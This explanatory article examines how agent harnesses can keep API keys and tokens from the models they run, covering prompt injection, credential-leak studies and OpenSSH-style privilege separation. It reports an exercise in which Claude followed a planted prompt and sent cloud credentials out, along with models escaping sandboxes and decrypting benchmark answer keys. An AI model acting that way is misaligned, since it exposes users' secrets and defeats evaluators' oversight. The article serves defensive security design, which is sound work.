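# Can an agent harness keep secrets from the model it runs?

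## The harness, the model and the secrets between them

An agent harness is the program that turns a language model into an agent. It sends text to the model, receives the model's replies and carries out the actions they specify, such as reading a file, running a command or calling a web service. Anthropic uses the term for the layer around the model that "provides the tools and manages the context". Examples include Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, and OpenAI's Codex. Many of the actions need a credential, such as a password, key or token, that a service accepts as proof of authority. The harness therefore holds credentials or can obtain them, while the model choosing the actions can be manipulated through the text it reads.

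The context is all the text the model receives when it produces its next reply. A tool call is a structured request in that reply, which the harness carries out. Code run by a tool call often runs in a sandbox, which limits the files, processes and network addresses the code can reach. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes a hosted agent service that also keeps a session log of every event, so that a new harness can continue the work if the old one crashes.

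### One task from start to finish

Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to fix a bug and open a pull request (a proposal to merge changes into a shared repository). The harness first assembles a request to the model. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) lists what Codex includes in this request: general instructions, definitions of the available tools, and a series of input items. These items include a description of the sandbox, any instructions the developer has saved, and the current folder and command shell, and they end with the developer's message about the bug.

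The harness sends all of this to the model provider in the body of a web request. It puts the credential, usually an API key or a login token, in a header of the same request. The provider's server builds the model's prompt from the body, so the model doesn't read the secret that the harness uses on every call.

In a worked example from Anthropic, an agent repairs an authentication module. The model first replies with a tool call, which is only a text request to run the project's tests. The harness runs the command as an ordinary process, on the developer's machine or in a sandbox. It then appends the output, which shows three failures, to the conversation and calls the model again. The model next requests two files, and the harness adds their contents. The model then requests an edit and a second test run, which passes. Instructions, tool definitions, tool inputs and tool outputs accumulate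 in the context until the harness has to compress the older parts into a summary.

The only credential any of these steps needs is the provider's. But the test process still runs with whatever access its environment gives it, and on a laptop Claude Code can run any command the user can. If a failing test prints its environment variables, any keys among them enter the model's context, even though nobody asked for them.

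Pushing the finished branch is the first step that needs permission from another service, here the code host GitHub. On a laptop, git can use the developer's own saved login. Claude Code on the web instead runs each session in a cloud virtual machine, where git has only a limited credential made for this purpose. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* explains that a proxy verifies this credential, checks details such as whether the push goes to the configured branch, and then attaches the real GitHub token. In its own hosted environments, Anthropic keeps the real token encrypted on its servers and never sends it into the virtual machine.

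In Managed Agents, the hosted service, setup code instead clones the repository with an access token and configures the local copy to use that token when connecting to GitHub, so that pushes work "without the agent ever handling the token itself". Git ordinarily keeps such settings in a file inside the repository. If the token is there, code in the sandbox could read it, even if the model never had a reason to look. Anthropic says it aims to ensure that tokens are never reachable from the sandbox, but does not explain how this setup achieves that.

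GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) sets out a detailed design for handling the pull request itself in Agentic Workflows, which run agents inside GitHub's automation service. The agent runs in a container, an isolated environment on a shared machine, and the design gives it no secrets. A proxy in a second container holds the token for the model provider and relays the agent's model calls. A gateway in a third container has sole access to the credentials for outside tools. While the agent works, it can read from GitHub but not change anything there directly, so its request to open a pull request goes into a buffer. Once the agent has exited, the buffered operations go through a series of fixed checks, and only what passes goes further. The checks filter out kinds of operation the workflow's author has not allowed, limit how many operations a run can make (three pull requests, for example), moderate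 the content and remove secrets.

In Claude Code on the web, by contrast, the agent pushes a new branch, and the user reviews the changes and creates the pull request. Either way, the loop ends when the model replies without calling a tool.

### What the model can reach

The model did not open a file or a network connection at any point in this task. Anthropic's *How tool use works* states that "the model never runs anything on its own." According to Bolin, the provider's software translates the prompt into a sequence of integers, the model produces more integers, and the software translates those back into text. The model cannot address the harness's memory or the disk. It receives a description of each tool and the result of each call, but never the program behind the tool. A provider key can stay in the harness's memory through hundreds of tool calls without the model learning anything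 about it.

A model can learn a secret that isn't in its training data in two ways. The secret can appear in the context because a user pasted it or a file contained it, or code that the harness runs for the model can read it. The output of that code normally goes back into the context, so code that can read a secret can usually pass it to the model. The code can also leak a secret that never enters the context, for example by reading a key and sending it to a stranger's server.

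For this reason it makes little sense to trust the code more than the model that asked for it. It also matters little who wrote the code. A script by the model, the project's own tests and a package that those tests download all run because of a tool call, and any of them may do something the developer did not expect. The model and all the code that runs at its request therefore form one untrusted side. GitHub's *Security Architecture* similarly assumes that an adversary may take over a container and make it do anything its privileges allow. Tools that run on the model provider's servers, such as web search, cannot read the developer's disk, but their results still enter the model's context.

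In an early version of Managed Agents, Anthropic ran the harness, the session log and the sandbox in one container, with credentials beside the code that the model generated. An attacker who could put instructions in text the model read only had to get it to read its own environment, and could then use the stolen tokens to start new, unrestricted sessions. Anthropic responded by moving the harness out of the container. It had considered issuing narrower tokens, but judged that this would assume limits on what the model could do with them, and models keep getting more capable.

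### The secrets a harness may hold

Four kinds of secret come up in the bug-fix task or lie close to it.

| Secret | What it opens | Where it usually lies | Use in the bug-fix task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key or login for the model provider | Model calls on someone's account | System keychain, a private file, an environment variable, or a proxy | Every call to the model |
| Tokens for other services | Repositories, databases, internal services | Tool configuration, a vault, or a proxy outside the sandbox | The push and the pull request |
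| The user's ambient credentials | Whatever the user can reach, such as cloud accounts and servers | Home directory, environment variables, project folder, logs | On a laptop, the push; otherwise none intended |
| Session tokens | The services one agent session needs | Inside the sandbox | Requests from the sandbox to a proxy |

Anthropic's *Authentication* lists several kinds of provider credential: subscription logins, API keys, credentials for cloud companies that resell the models, and tokens from a company's own gateway. They differ in what a thief would gain. An API key is static, while a token for unattended scripts lasts a year but permits only model requests. On macOS, Claude Code stores its login in the system's encrypted keychain or, if saving there fails, in a file that only the user's account may read. On Linux it always uses such a file. The file's permissions block other people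 on the machine, but not a command that the agent runs under the user's own account.

Ambient credentials are the hardest to count. A program can reach them because of where it runs, even though nobody decided to give them to the agent. GitHub says a manipulated agent could find them in configuration files, SSH keys (which give access to remote servers), the Linux kernel's information on running processes, and workflow logs. The project folder is another possible source, since Anthropic warns that even read-only access to code can expose credentials.

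Protecting secrets by file name can leave gaps, as Claude Code's feature for uploading a local repository to a cloud session shows. On macOS and Linux, it leaves out uncommitted changes to files whose names suggest keys or credentials, but if a developer has already committed such a file, the session starts with the committed version. On native Windows, it uploads uncommitted changes to tracked files whatever their names.

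Session tokens are less valuable secrets used in place of the other three. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent for general office work, runs the agent's code in a virtual machine on the user's computer. According to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, the real credentials stay in the computer's keychain, and the virtual machine gets a session token with reduced rights, which can expire or be invalidated without affecting the user's own login. Such a token is still a secret, because if it is a bearer token, meaning that it works for anyone who holds a copy, a thief can use it for as long as it stays valid.

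### Three questions about each secret

Whether a harness can keep secrets from its model depends on the secret and on what "keep" means. It helps to put three questions to each credential:

1. Can the secret enter the context?
2. Can code run for the model read it?
3. Can the model have it used without reading it?

A model may be able to read or use a secret that the harness keeps out of the prompt. If a provider key is stored in an environment variable on a laptop, the harness never writes it into the prompt, but the model could run one command that prints it into the context. The GitHub token behind the web version's proxy is better protected, since neither the model nor the code in the virtual machine can read it. The model can still cause the token to be used if it requests a push.

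That use is the reason for giving an agent access to a credential, so a harness cannot simply forbid it. The risk depends on how much the model can do with the credential. A proxy that attached the token to every request it received would keep the token confidential but let the model do anything the token allows. Security engineers call such a program a confused deputy because someone who lacks its legitimate authority can induce it to use that authority for them. GitHub notes that even agents that hold no secrets can flood a repository with pointless issues and pull requests, or add objectionable links, which is why Agentic Workflows checks every write after the agent has stopped.

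### Where the danger comes from

Anthropic sorts the risks of agents into user misuse, model misbehaviour and external attackers. Misuse can be careless as well as malicious. A user may tell the agent to get around an annoying check, or to run a destructive command they don't understand. Misbehaviour means harmful action that nobody requested. Anthropic has seen its models escape a sandbox to finish a task, search a project's history for the answers to a coding test, and work out which benchmark they were taking in order to decrypt its answer key. More capable models make fewer plain mistakes, but they are also better at finding routes that nobody thought to block. External attackers can attack the harness or its proxies with conventional methods, or use prompt injection to act through the model.

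In a prompt injection, a model follows instructions hidden in material it reads. The term dates from 2022. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 article by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, traces the weakness to developers joining their own instructions and untrusted content into one prompt, then treating the reply as if a firm boundary separated the two. In the article's example, a candidate adds hidden text to a CV telling a recruiting system's model to approve the application, and the model may follow it. This is the indirect form of the attack, in which the attacker has no access to the system and only writes something it will later process.

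In SQL injection, an older attack than prompt injection, a database executes text that an attacker typed into a web form. Programmers can prevent this by passing the text to the database separately from the command, so that the database engine never interprets it as an instruction. A language model only predicts the next piece of text from all the text so far, so it has no comparable place to enforce that separation. David C concludes that prompt injection may never have a complete fix and that designers should limit the damage it can do.

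A coding agent reads a lot of text written by strangers. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), who analysed a large public competition in indirect prompt injection, list emails, documents and code repositories as typical channels for such attacks. In the bug-fix task, the injected instruction could be in a README file, a code comment or the bug report.

Models have become much harder to fool. In Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4.7 on a benchmark from the security firm Gray Swan, attackers succeeded about 0.1% of the time with a single attempt and 5 to 6% of the time with 100 attempts that adapted to the model's responses. For the later Opus 5, The Decoder reported no successes in 129 browser scenarios and a 2.0% success rate after 15 attempts in a different Gray Swan test, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026)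 reports that attacks on GPT-5.6 succeeded more often through tools and external content than through direct chat, and a coding agent gets most of its text through tools. These rates are good for a model but still too high for protecting secrets, because an attacker can often try again and needs only one success to copy a key.

One boundary has to hold against all three sources of risk because the harness cannot reliably tell them apart. A request to read a credentials file is the same tool call whether the user wanted it, the model chose it as a shortcut, or an attacker planted it in a README. In February 2026, during an internal exercise at Anthropic, a researcher sent an employee an ordinary-looking email with a prompt to paste into Claude Code. Among routine setup steps, the prompt told Claude to read the employee's cloud credentials and send them to an outside address. Claude did so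 in 24 of 25 runs. A filter that looks for departures from the user's wishes could not catch this because the instructions came from a legitimate user.

Human approval is a weak safeguard because users accepted roughly 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts. Anthropic's automated reviewer stops about 83% of overeager actions. But if a credential never enters the sandbox, code running there cannot copy it out.

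Even that boundary cannot stop users from pasting their own passwords into the conversation, but it can stop the agent from fetching a secret and sending it out when a user makes a careless request. In the phishing exercise, blocking either access to the credentials folder or the outgoing transfer would have prevented this.

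## Secrets that enter the model's context

When a user pastes an API key into a conversation with an agent, the harness sends the key to the model provider with that message and with every later request, unless it removes the key. It cannot recall requests it has already sent, and by then the key may have reached places the harness does not control. The dependable remedy is to rotate the key, which means getting a new one from the service and having the service reject the old one.

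### Where the copies go

*API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues, 2026) lists the main places where a pasted secret ends up: conversation history, logs, memory stores, generated code and the details that programs attach to error reports. Most of these keep text by design and make it easy to find again.

Harnesses save the conversation history, including any secrets in it, so that a user can resume a session. Both ends of the connection also keep logs, and *SlotGuard* (Xia and Park, 2026) points out that a provider may retain, log or cache what it receives even if it doesn't train on it. Saved memory can carry a secret into unrelated work. *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* (Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2026) notes that always-on assistants keep credentials in memory files, which then become part of the model's context.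 When the harness has the model summarize a long conversation, the model may copy a key into the summary because the remaining work seems to need it. If the model writes the key into a script and the developer commits that script, everyone with access to the repository can read the key.

*Soei* (2026), which describes a system for recording the work of coding agents, gives an idea of how fast the copies multiply. It reports a search of one developer's agent logs from 45 sessions over five months. The search found credential-like strings in 1,326 records from 16 of the sessions. Only 44 of those records were prompts typed by the developer. Another 654 were the agent's own messages and 628 were arguments to tool calls, so the agent was repeating secrets and passing them into commands. Many of the matches may be false alarms, but 208 were high-confidence, and those came from just five tokens.

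An agent that publishes text can include an API key in it. *Agents in the Wild* (2026) describes a scan of public posts and comments on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. The scan found 572 strings in the format of API keys, posted by 101 agents, but did not establish how many of the strings were working keys.

### How secrets get in

Some users paste secrets into their conversations with a model. *WildCode Revisited* (2025) searched a collection of real chatbot conversations for secrets. The researchers used text patterns to select 1,380 conversations for a trained classifier to check, and concluded that the results included real API keys. They withheld the list because some of the keys were still in use.

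Secrets also enter the context from configuration files, which a coding agent reads as part of its work. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting AI applications to outside services, has led to many new configuration files. *Agent Authenticator* (2026) cites a survey of public GitHub repositories that found 24,008 secrets in MCP configuration files, 2,117 of them valid. It also cites an analysis of 5,205 open-source MCP servers in which 53% relied on static keys or personal access tokens, and a configuration file is the easiest place to store a static key.

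A tool can also print a secret. In an example from Xia and Park, a debugging command listed the processes running on a machine. The list included an experiment's full command line, which contained a cloud API key as a default value. A program that fails to reach its database may also print an error message with the whole connection address, which often includes the password.

### What agent skills leak

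A skill is a package of written instructions and scripts that an agent loads for a particular kind of task. Skills often run on the user's machine, where they can access the user's credentials already available there. In *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how often skills expose those credentials. They drew a stratified random sample of 17,022 skills, a tenth of those on SkillsMP, a large open marketplace, on 12 February 2026. They defined a leak as any exposure of a credential to a recipient or channel that the skill neither declared nor needed.

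They first searched the instructions and code for terms linked to nine kinds of credential, and dropped the 8,343 skills with no match. They kept a match in the instructions if the surrounding sentences paired a credential with an action such as sending or logging it, or resembled a known form of manipulation. They kept a match in the code if the credential went into a function that prints, writes to a file or uses the network. This left 3,156 skills.

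The researchers then ran each of these skills in a container with Claude Code and fake credentials that carried a marker unique to that skill. They ran each skill three times on its advertised task and three times with hostile instructions in the material it read. They kept the 1,427 skills that showed signs of a leak in at least two ordinary runs or at least one hostile run. Three of the researchers read the documentation for each remaining skill and judged whether the exposure was a declared and necessary part of its work. They classed 907 skills as benign, 437 as negligent and 83 as malicious.

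In all, 520 skills, or 3.1% of the sample, leaked credentials, through 1,708 separate issues. Negligence accounted for 1,371 of the issues:

| Type of negligence | Typical form | Issues | Skills affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information exposure | Credentials in printed output, debug logs or responses | 1,007 | 352 |
| Hardcoded credentials | Keys written into code, documentation or configuration | 249 | 107 |
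| Insecure storage | Credentials passed as command-line arguments or in web addresses | 110 | 77 |
| Artifact leakage | Keys left in shell history, temporary files or caches | 5 | 5 |

The other 337 issues were in the malicious skills. Of these, 176 were ways to take control of the machine, 116 were ways to disguise code, and 40 were direct thefts of credentials or other data.

Printed output causes most of the issues because the harness adds it to the model's context. Developers add print statements to check that a script has the right token, which does little harm on their own terminal. One skill for Google Workspace printed both its access token and the refresh token used to obtain new ones. Debug logging accounts for 59% of all 1,708 issues. The figure in the paper's abstract, 73.5% of vulnerabilities, is actually its share of the negligence issues only.

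Chen and colleagues also say that 466 of the skills leak during normal execution, but their own breakdown gives a lower figure. In ordinary use, 283 skills met the threshold for a leak, while the other 237 met it only when exposed to hostile instructions. A model that is harder to fool would reduce the 237, but would do little about a script that prints its token every time it runs.

The method probably misses leaks. The first keyword search excluded almost half the sample, so a credential under an unusual name would never have reached the later stages. The code analysis handled only Python and JavaScript, looked within one function at a time, and lost track of a secret once the program copied it to another variable. The test runs lasted at most two minutes and could not trigger every branch of a program. The 3.1% figure covers only one marketplace, and the distinction between negligence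 and malice depends on the reviewers' judgement, although they agreed closely with one another.

After the researchers reported their findings, SkillsMP removed all the malicious skills and developers fixed 91.6% of the hardcoded cases. But the same credentials remained in more than 50 independent copies of the repositories.

### Telling the model to keep the secret

The simplest defence for a developer who puts a key in the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before the user's messages, is to tell the model never to reveal it. *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets* (Serpa, Rocha and Pedrini, 2026) reports a test of this defence on 363 models offered by OpenRouter, a service that resells access to models from many providers. Each model received a random 16-character code and detailed instructions to protect it. An AI agent, steered by a researcher, then tried to talk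 the model into disclosing the code.

It succeeded with 296 models. Another 17 could not take part, for example because they handled only audio. The remaining 50 never disclosed the code. They include many of the strongest models, among them Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, while the slightly older Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.4 disclosed it. One late phase of the campaign, aimed mostly at the models that had resisted so far, produced only one more disclosure in roughly 2,700 conversations.

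With the best current models, telling the model to keep a secret offers real protection against someone who simply asks for it, even persistently. Serpa and colleagues did not test instructions hidden in files or tool results, which are the bigger concern for a coding agent. The secret code in their tests was a meaningless string, and a model might guard something labelled as a password more carefully.

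A model can also reveal information about a secret while refusing to state it. Fairoze and colleagues gave eight commercial models a secret number to protect, and all of them refused every direct request. The researchers collected the models' answers to harmless prompts, such as requests for lists of numbers, and trained a small model to guess the secret from them. The small model guessed two-digit secrets correctly every time for Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and it guessed all four digits of longer secrets 82% of the time for Opus. Two of the eight models showed no measurable leakage with secrets of four or more digits.

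Fairoze and colleagues propose that a model told to protect a number avoids producing it, leaving a gap that shows up across many answers. This fits an odd result on Opus, where a terse instruction left the guesser no better than chance, while a long and emphatic policy raised its accuracy to 64% per digit. GPT-5.4 behaved similarly, but Gemini leaked strongly under every wording.

These results do not show that an attacker could reconstruct an API key from harmless answers. Keys are much longer than the numbers in the experiment, accuracy fell as the secrets grew, and the attacker had to know the secret's length and train against the same model. The data also date from April 2026, several model generations ago. Short secrets such as PINs and identity numbers are more exposed. When Fairoze and colleagues let the attacker inject instructions into a personal assistant, the attack recovered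 complete nine-digit US Social Security numbers in 52 of 70 trials with Opus and 29 of 70 with Gemini.

An instruction not to reveal the key would protect only the model's replies, even if the model followed it perfectly. The key would still be in the provider's logs and the saved history, and code with access to either could read it regardless.

### Scanning text before it reaches the model

A scanner in the harness can remove credentials from prompts and tool output before the text enters the context. Chen and colleagues recommend this for printed output. It would catch many of the accidents in their sample, since keys from large providers often begin with a recognisable prefix.

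Passwords have no fixed format. In *LLM-Redactor*, Agyemang, Kponyo and colleagues (2026) tested several methods on 300 synthetic configuration files and code snippets containing 730 labelled secrets. Pattern matching alone caught every AWS access key and bearer token but missed the passwords, and 52% of the secrets got through in whole or in part. Adding software that recognises names and other personal details cut this to 32%. The best combinations cut it to about 6%, mainly because a small model on the user's machine answered the easier requests, so their text never went to the provider.

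Results also depend on the scanner's rules. NovaFabric, a recorder for agent runs, applies a similar scanner to its saved recordings. *NovaFabric* (2026) lists bearer tokens, private keys in the common PEM format, passwords and database connection strings among the scanner's blind spots, so it misses a type of secret that Agyemang's patterns caught. An earlier paper on the recorder, also titled *NovaFabric* (2026), reports that a planted token went unredacted in all ten runs because it matched none of the scanner's rules, and the researchers withdrew a perfect score from a previous draft. After they repaired the test data, the scanner caught every token it was designed to catch, but this is little evidence of how it handles other formats.

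The text that the scanner substitutes for a secret also matters. Xia and Park planted 852 credentials in synthetic agent sessions. When labels giving each secret's type were used, 23.5% of the credentials were still recoverable, because some were split across the transcript or embedded in other text. When a generic marker replaced every sensitive value, including file paths, the success rate on 200 tasks fell to 2.5% because the model could no longer write working commands.

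Xia and Park's own system, SlotGuard, replaces each secret it detects with a fake value in the same format, tracks related fragments during the session, and restores the real value when a tool needs it. No planted credential leaked, and task success stayed within about ten percentage points of the original for all four models tested. The tests used synthetic sessions, and Xia and Park do not claim that SlotGuard detects every secret. They also assume that local tools can be trusted. SlotGuard hides a credential from the model provider, but the program that receives the real value can read it. A malicious program could then send it elsewhere, bypassing the scanner.

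Scanning therefore works best against accidents. It takes little time, around 14 microseconds per turn for SlotGuard's basic rules, so it makes sense to run it even where the harness has stronger protection. A harness that relied on scanning alone would miss any secret that didn't match one of the patterns. The same limitation applies when a proxy masks secrets in a service's responses.

### Keeping the secret out of the text

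The third defence is to keep the credential out of text entirely. The model refers to it by name, for example by requesting a call to "the company's GitHub account", and trusted software outside the model's reach supplies the token. Kenney and colleagues, who also tested a vault built this way, point out that most of the copy sites then never receive the secret. The model can't reveal the token under pressure because it never receives it, and the token can't be preserved in a summary or memory file.

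This protection fails if code run for the model can read the credential, and it doesn't limit what the model can do with it.

It also leaves a practical problem. Many credentials come from a person, who has to enter them somewhere, and for someone working with an agent, the obvious place is the chat.

### Entering a secret through a web page

In MCP, a server offers tools for an outside service, and a client inside the AI application calls them. When the server needs more information from the user, it can send a request through a separate channel, a process called elicitation. In form mode, the client displays a form and passes the answers back to the server. In URL mode, added in November 2025, the server sends a web address and the user enters the information on that page.

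According to the Model Context Protocol's *Elicitation* (2026) page, servers must not use form mode to request passwords, API keys, access tokens or payment credentials, and must use URL mode instead. They may use a form for names and email addresses. The current version of the specification is dated 28 July 2026, and Granados (2026), in *MCP 2026 changes the rules*, still described it as the latest in September.

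Suppose an agent calls a tool that needs an API key the server doesn't have. The server asks for input and gives the address of its own page. The client shows the user the full address and asks for consent to open it. It must then open the page so that neither the client nor the model can inspect the content or what the user types. On an iPhone, for instance, the specification allows a system browser view, which the app cannot inspect, but not an embedded one, which it can. The user enters the key, and the server stores it under that user's identity. The client then repeats the original tool call, which the server can now complete.

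The client is told only that the user agreed to open the page. Earlier versions had a message saying that the user had finished, but the Model Context Protocol (2026) change log records its removal in July, so the client now checks by retrying the call. The server must not send the credential back to the client afterwards, and the web address must not contain one.

A link that asks for credentials can also be used for phishing. The specification describes an attacker who starts a request on an honest server and tricks another user of that server into opening the link. The victim logs in to an outside service, and the server attaches the resulting tokens to the attacker's session. To prevent this, the server has to verify that the same person started the request and opened the link.

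Some clients support only form mode, so a server must not send them a URL request. It must not ask for the secret in a form either, so it has to find another safe method or give up. The Agent Client Protocol, a separate standard for communication between coding agents and the programs people use them in, explicitly forbids the agent from falling back to a form. It adapts MCP's rules for handling web addresses and also bars agents from placing credentials obtained this way in the model's context.

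These rules are for people who write software, and the protocol cannot enforce them. A malicious server can still present a form or a convincing web page that asks for a password, and the user has to notice the deception. A legitimate server also has to store the credential somewhere. If that is a file under the developer's account, a command the agent runs may still be able to read it.

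## Privilege separation in operating systems and what carries over

Long before AI agents, operating-system designers had to handle programs that read untrusted input while holding privileges that the input's sender must not gain. Their standard remedy is privilege separation, which splits a program into a small trusted part that holds the privileges and a larger untrusted part that must request each use of them. A harness could keep a credential from the code it runs in the same way.

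### Two principles from 1975

The reasoning goes back to 1975, when Saltzer and Schroeder, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, listed eight principles for designing protection. Two of them bear directly on a harness:

- **Least privilege:** a program should have only the privileges its job requires. An agent that fixes a bug needs to edit the project, but it doesn't need the developer's cloud keys.
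- **Complete mediation:** "Every access to every object must be checked for authority." A harness fails this test if its file tool refuses to open a key file but a shell command can print it.

Least privilege limits the damage from a mistake and leaves fewer programs to audit when someone misuses a privilege. Complete mediation also applies during start-up, recovery and shutdown, and it requires reliably identifying the source of each request. Saltzer and Schroeder were wary of programs that reuse the result of an earlier check, because the permission may have changed since. A harness does this if it lets a user approve a command once for a whole session.

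Saltzer and Schroeder offered the principles as warnings, not absolute rules. A design that violates one may still be safe, but its designers should find out why.

### How OpenSSH splits its server

OpenSSH is free software for logging in to another computer over a network, using the SSH protocol. Its server must accept data from anyone who connects, before verifying who they are. It also needs the powers of the superuser, the Unix account that can do almost anything, to check passwords, open terminals and prove the server's identity with a private key. In older versions, one process did all this for each connection, so a bug in the code that read network data could give a stranger control of the whole machine.

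Provos, Friedl and Honeyman (2003), in *Preventing Privilege Escalation*, explain how they divided that process. For each connection, a privileged process called the monitor starts an unprivileged child. Before the child reads anything from the network, it switches to a user identity that nothing else uses and limits its view of the file system to an empty directory where it can't create files. The operating system prevents the child from controlling the monitor, and the two communicate through a socket, a two-way channel between processes.

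The child handles the hostile input, which includes unpacking, decrypting and decompressing whatever the stranger sends. For anything that needs privilege, it sends the monitor one of a fixed set of requests. The monitor tracks how far the login has progressed and accepts only the requests that make sense at that point:

1. At first, the child can request only the numbers it needs to set up encryption and a signature that proves the server's identity.
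2. Once encryption is in place, it can only ask whether a user name is valid.
3. It can then ask the monitor to check a password or another proof of identity.
4. If the proof is good, the child hands over the state of the connection and exits. The monitor starts a new child with the identity of the user who logged in.

If the child makes any other request, the monitor terminates.

The child never receives the private key. It sends the monitor a digest of the values exchanged so far and gets back a signature. Provos and colleagues say that no request in the interface should export sensitive information. Password checks follow the same rule. The child submits what the user typed and learns only whether it was correct, so it never sees the password database.

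### What an attacker gains by taking over the child

Provos and colleagues assume that an attacker can exploit a bug and gain complete control of the child. Before login, this achieves little. The attacker has no files to read and can't interfere with the monitor or with the children that serve other connections. They can still use up processor time and open network connections from the server, which helps if other machines trust its address. They can also send malformed requests in the hope of finding a bug in the monitor, so the monitor accepts only a short list of requests and checks each one strictly.

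A hijacked child process can read the password that passes through it. But each connection has its own child process, so an attacker who hijacks the one on their own connection learns only a password they sent themselves.

The child that runs after login has all the user's privileges. Provos and colleagues accept this because someone who has logged in can run commands as that user anyway. At this stage, the split protects the machine from the user but doesn't protect the user's files from the child. A harness on a laptop has to protect those files, so the better model for it is the child that runs before login, which can't access them.

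### How much code lost its privileges

After the split, 17,589 lines of code (67.7%), including outside libraries for encryption and compression, ran without special privilege, and the other 8,391 lines still needed it. In OpenSSH's own code, the unprivileged share was 75%. Provos and colleagues changed about 950 of 44,000 existing lines and added about 3,000. The split had no noticeable effect on speed.

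From these figures they estimated that two thirds of future bugs would no longer give an attacker extra privileges. They call this a back-of-the-envelope analysis, and it assumes bugs are spread evenly through the code. The record of past bugs is better evidence. They list five serious flaws that the split would have contained, three of which an attacker could have exploited without logging in. One was in an outside compression library, so reviewing OpenSSH's own code could not have found it. Their design also contained flaws that nobody knew about when they built it.

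### The SSH agent: using a key without copying it

The SSH agent, usually run as ssh-agent, is a small program that holds a user's private keys and signs data for other programs. It is not an AI agent. *Secure Shell (SSH) Agent Protocol* (Miller, 2026) specifies its protocol as a proposed internet standard, although ssh-agent is much older. Friedl, one of the three people who split OpenSSH into privileged and unprivileged parts, designed the protocol and wrote the first implementation.

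A program can ask ssh-agent to list its keys, sign data, add or remove a key, or lock itself with a passphrase. To log in to a server, the program names one of the keys, sends the agent the data to sign, and receives a signature. None of the standard requests returns a private key. According to OpenBSD's *ssh-agent* manual page, a program on a remote machine can also request signatures through a forwarded connection while the keys stay on the user's computer.

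When adding a key, the user can set a time after which ssh-agent deletes it, or require confirmation for every use. If ssh-agent doesn't recognise a restriction, it must refuse the key instead of ignoring the restriction. This follows another of Saltzer and Schroeder's principles, fail-safe defaults, under which a program has no access unless something explicitly permits it.

Miller says the main aim is to stop an attacker who can reach ssh-agent from copying its keys. The attacker may still be able to use them, since any program that can connect to its socket can usually request signatures. OpenBSD's manual warns that the socket is "easily abused by root or another instance of the same user", and a coding agent on a laptop normally runs commands as that same user.

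Keeping a thief from copying the key is still worthwhile. A copied key can be used from anywhere until someone revokes it, while a thief who can only request signatures from ssh-agent can't get new ones after losing access to it.

This design depends on servers that accept a signature as proof and don't need the key. Many web services instead require a bearer token in the request, so the trusted part of a harness has to send the request itself or add the token after the request has left the untrusted side.

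### Both patterns in a harness

| Role | OpenSSH server | ssh-agent | Agent harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted part | The monitor | ssh-agent itself | The component that holds the credentials |
| Untrusted part | The child that reads network data | Programs that request signatures | The model and all code run at its request |
| Hostile input | Data from anyone who connects | Whatever those programs have read | Files, web pages and tool output |
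| Requests | A fixed list that changes as login proceeds | List, sign, add, remove, lock | Tool calls that need a credential |
| Reply | A signature, a yes or no, a terminal | A signature | The outside service's response |
| Barrier | A separate user identity and an empty directory | Protected memory and a private socket | A sandbox, another user account or another machine |

*Parallax* (Fokou, 2026) explicitly applies the OpenSSH pattern to an agent. The model's reasoning runs in an unprivileged process, which can reach a privileged execution engine only through a defined interface. The engine checks each proposed action before carrying it out.

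Fokou counts the tools as part of the trusted engine. That suits a tool with one fixed function, such as opening a pull request. A project's tests belong on the untrusted side, so they need their own restricted process.

A harness is harder to separate from the processes it starts than from the model, which can only send text. If the harness, acting as the privileged monitor, runs a shell command with its own rights, the child process gets the same privileges as the monitor. *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (2026), an audit of source code, found this problem in agents that run on a user's machine. Every stage of the agents' work had the same privileges, so no internal boundary would contain a fault in one component.

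### What carries over

The trusted part of a harness, which holds the credentials, can be small because most of an agent's work is reading files, running tests and editing code, and these tasks don't require that part. In OpenSSH, the monitor's own code was 900 lines, although it also relied on privileged code for authentication and encryption. Developers can review a component of that size line by line, but that is hardly practical for a whole harness.

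A harness can also keep the interface between the model and the trusted part narrow. For a request to open a pull request from a particular branch, the trusted part can check the repository, the branch and the number of requests so far, much as GitHub's Agentic Workflows do. For a request to run an arbitrary command with a token in the environment, it has nothing comparable to check, and the command can read the token. Allowing only a few simple requests also gives an attacker fewer ways to exploit a bug in the trusted part.

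The principle of letting a program use a secret without being able to export it also carries over, provided that it covers every request. A harness might never reveal its own token but allow a call that creates a new one and returns it in the reply, which would give the model a working credential. The rule Provos and colleagues set for the monitor's interface would exclude such a call.

These protections don't depend on the model's good behaviour. If the operating system denies a process access to a file, the process can't open it, however persuasive the injected instructions were.

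### What does not carry over

OpenSSH's monitor can make good decisions because a login follows a known sequence and the monitor has the facts it needs. It checks the password itself, so it can determine whether a user has logged in. Provos and colleagues contrast the monitor with general tools that confine a program from outside. These tools can't detect a login, so they have to permit everything that a logged-in user might do.

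Whether an agent's request should be allowed often depends on what the user wants. A request to send a spreadsheet to an outside address can look the same whether the address came from the user or from an injected instruction. The harness has the user's instructions, but they are written in ordinary language and don't specify most of the steps. The monitor can check that a request is well formed and within set limits, but it can't reliably judge the request's purpose.

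A harness could use a second model to make that judgement. *Ring-0 by Default* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) points out that this reviewer still reads text that the agent controls. The reviewer may catch many bad requests, but an attacker can try to manipulate it too.

A fixed list of requests would also make a general agent much less useful, since users expect it to find steps that nobody planned. OpenSSH's approach suits narrow jobs better. An agent that only labels bug reports could manage with two or three kinds of request.

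OpenSSH can also be much stricter about errors than a harness can. A working child never sends a forbidden request, so the monitor can treat one as a sign of attack. Models make malformed or forbidden tool calls even when they aren't under attack, so a harness that shut down at the first one would be hard to use. It normally returns an error and lets the model try something else, which gives an attacker who controls the model the same chance.

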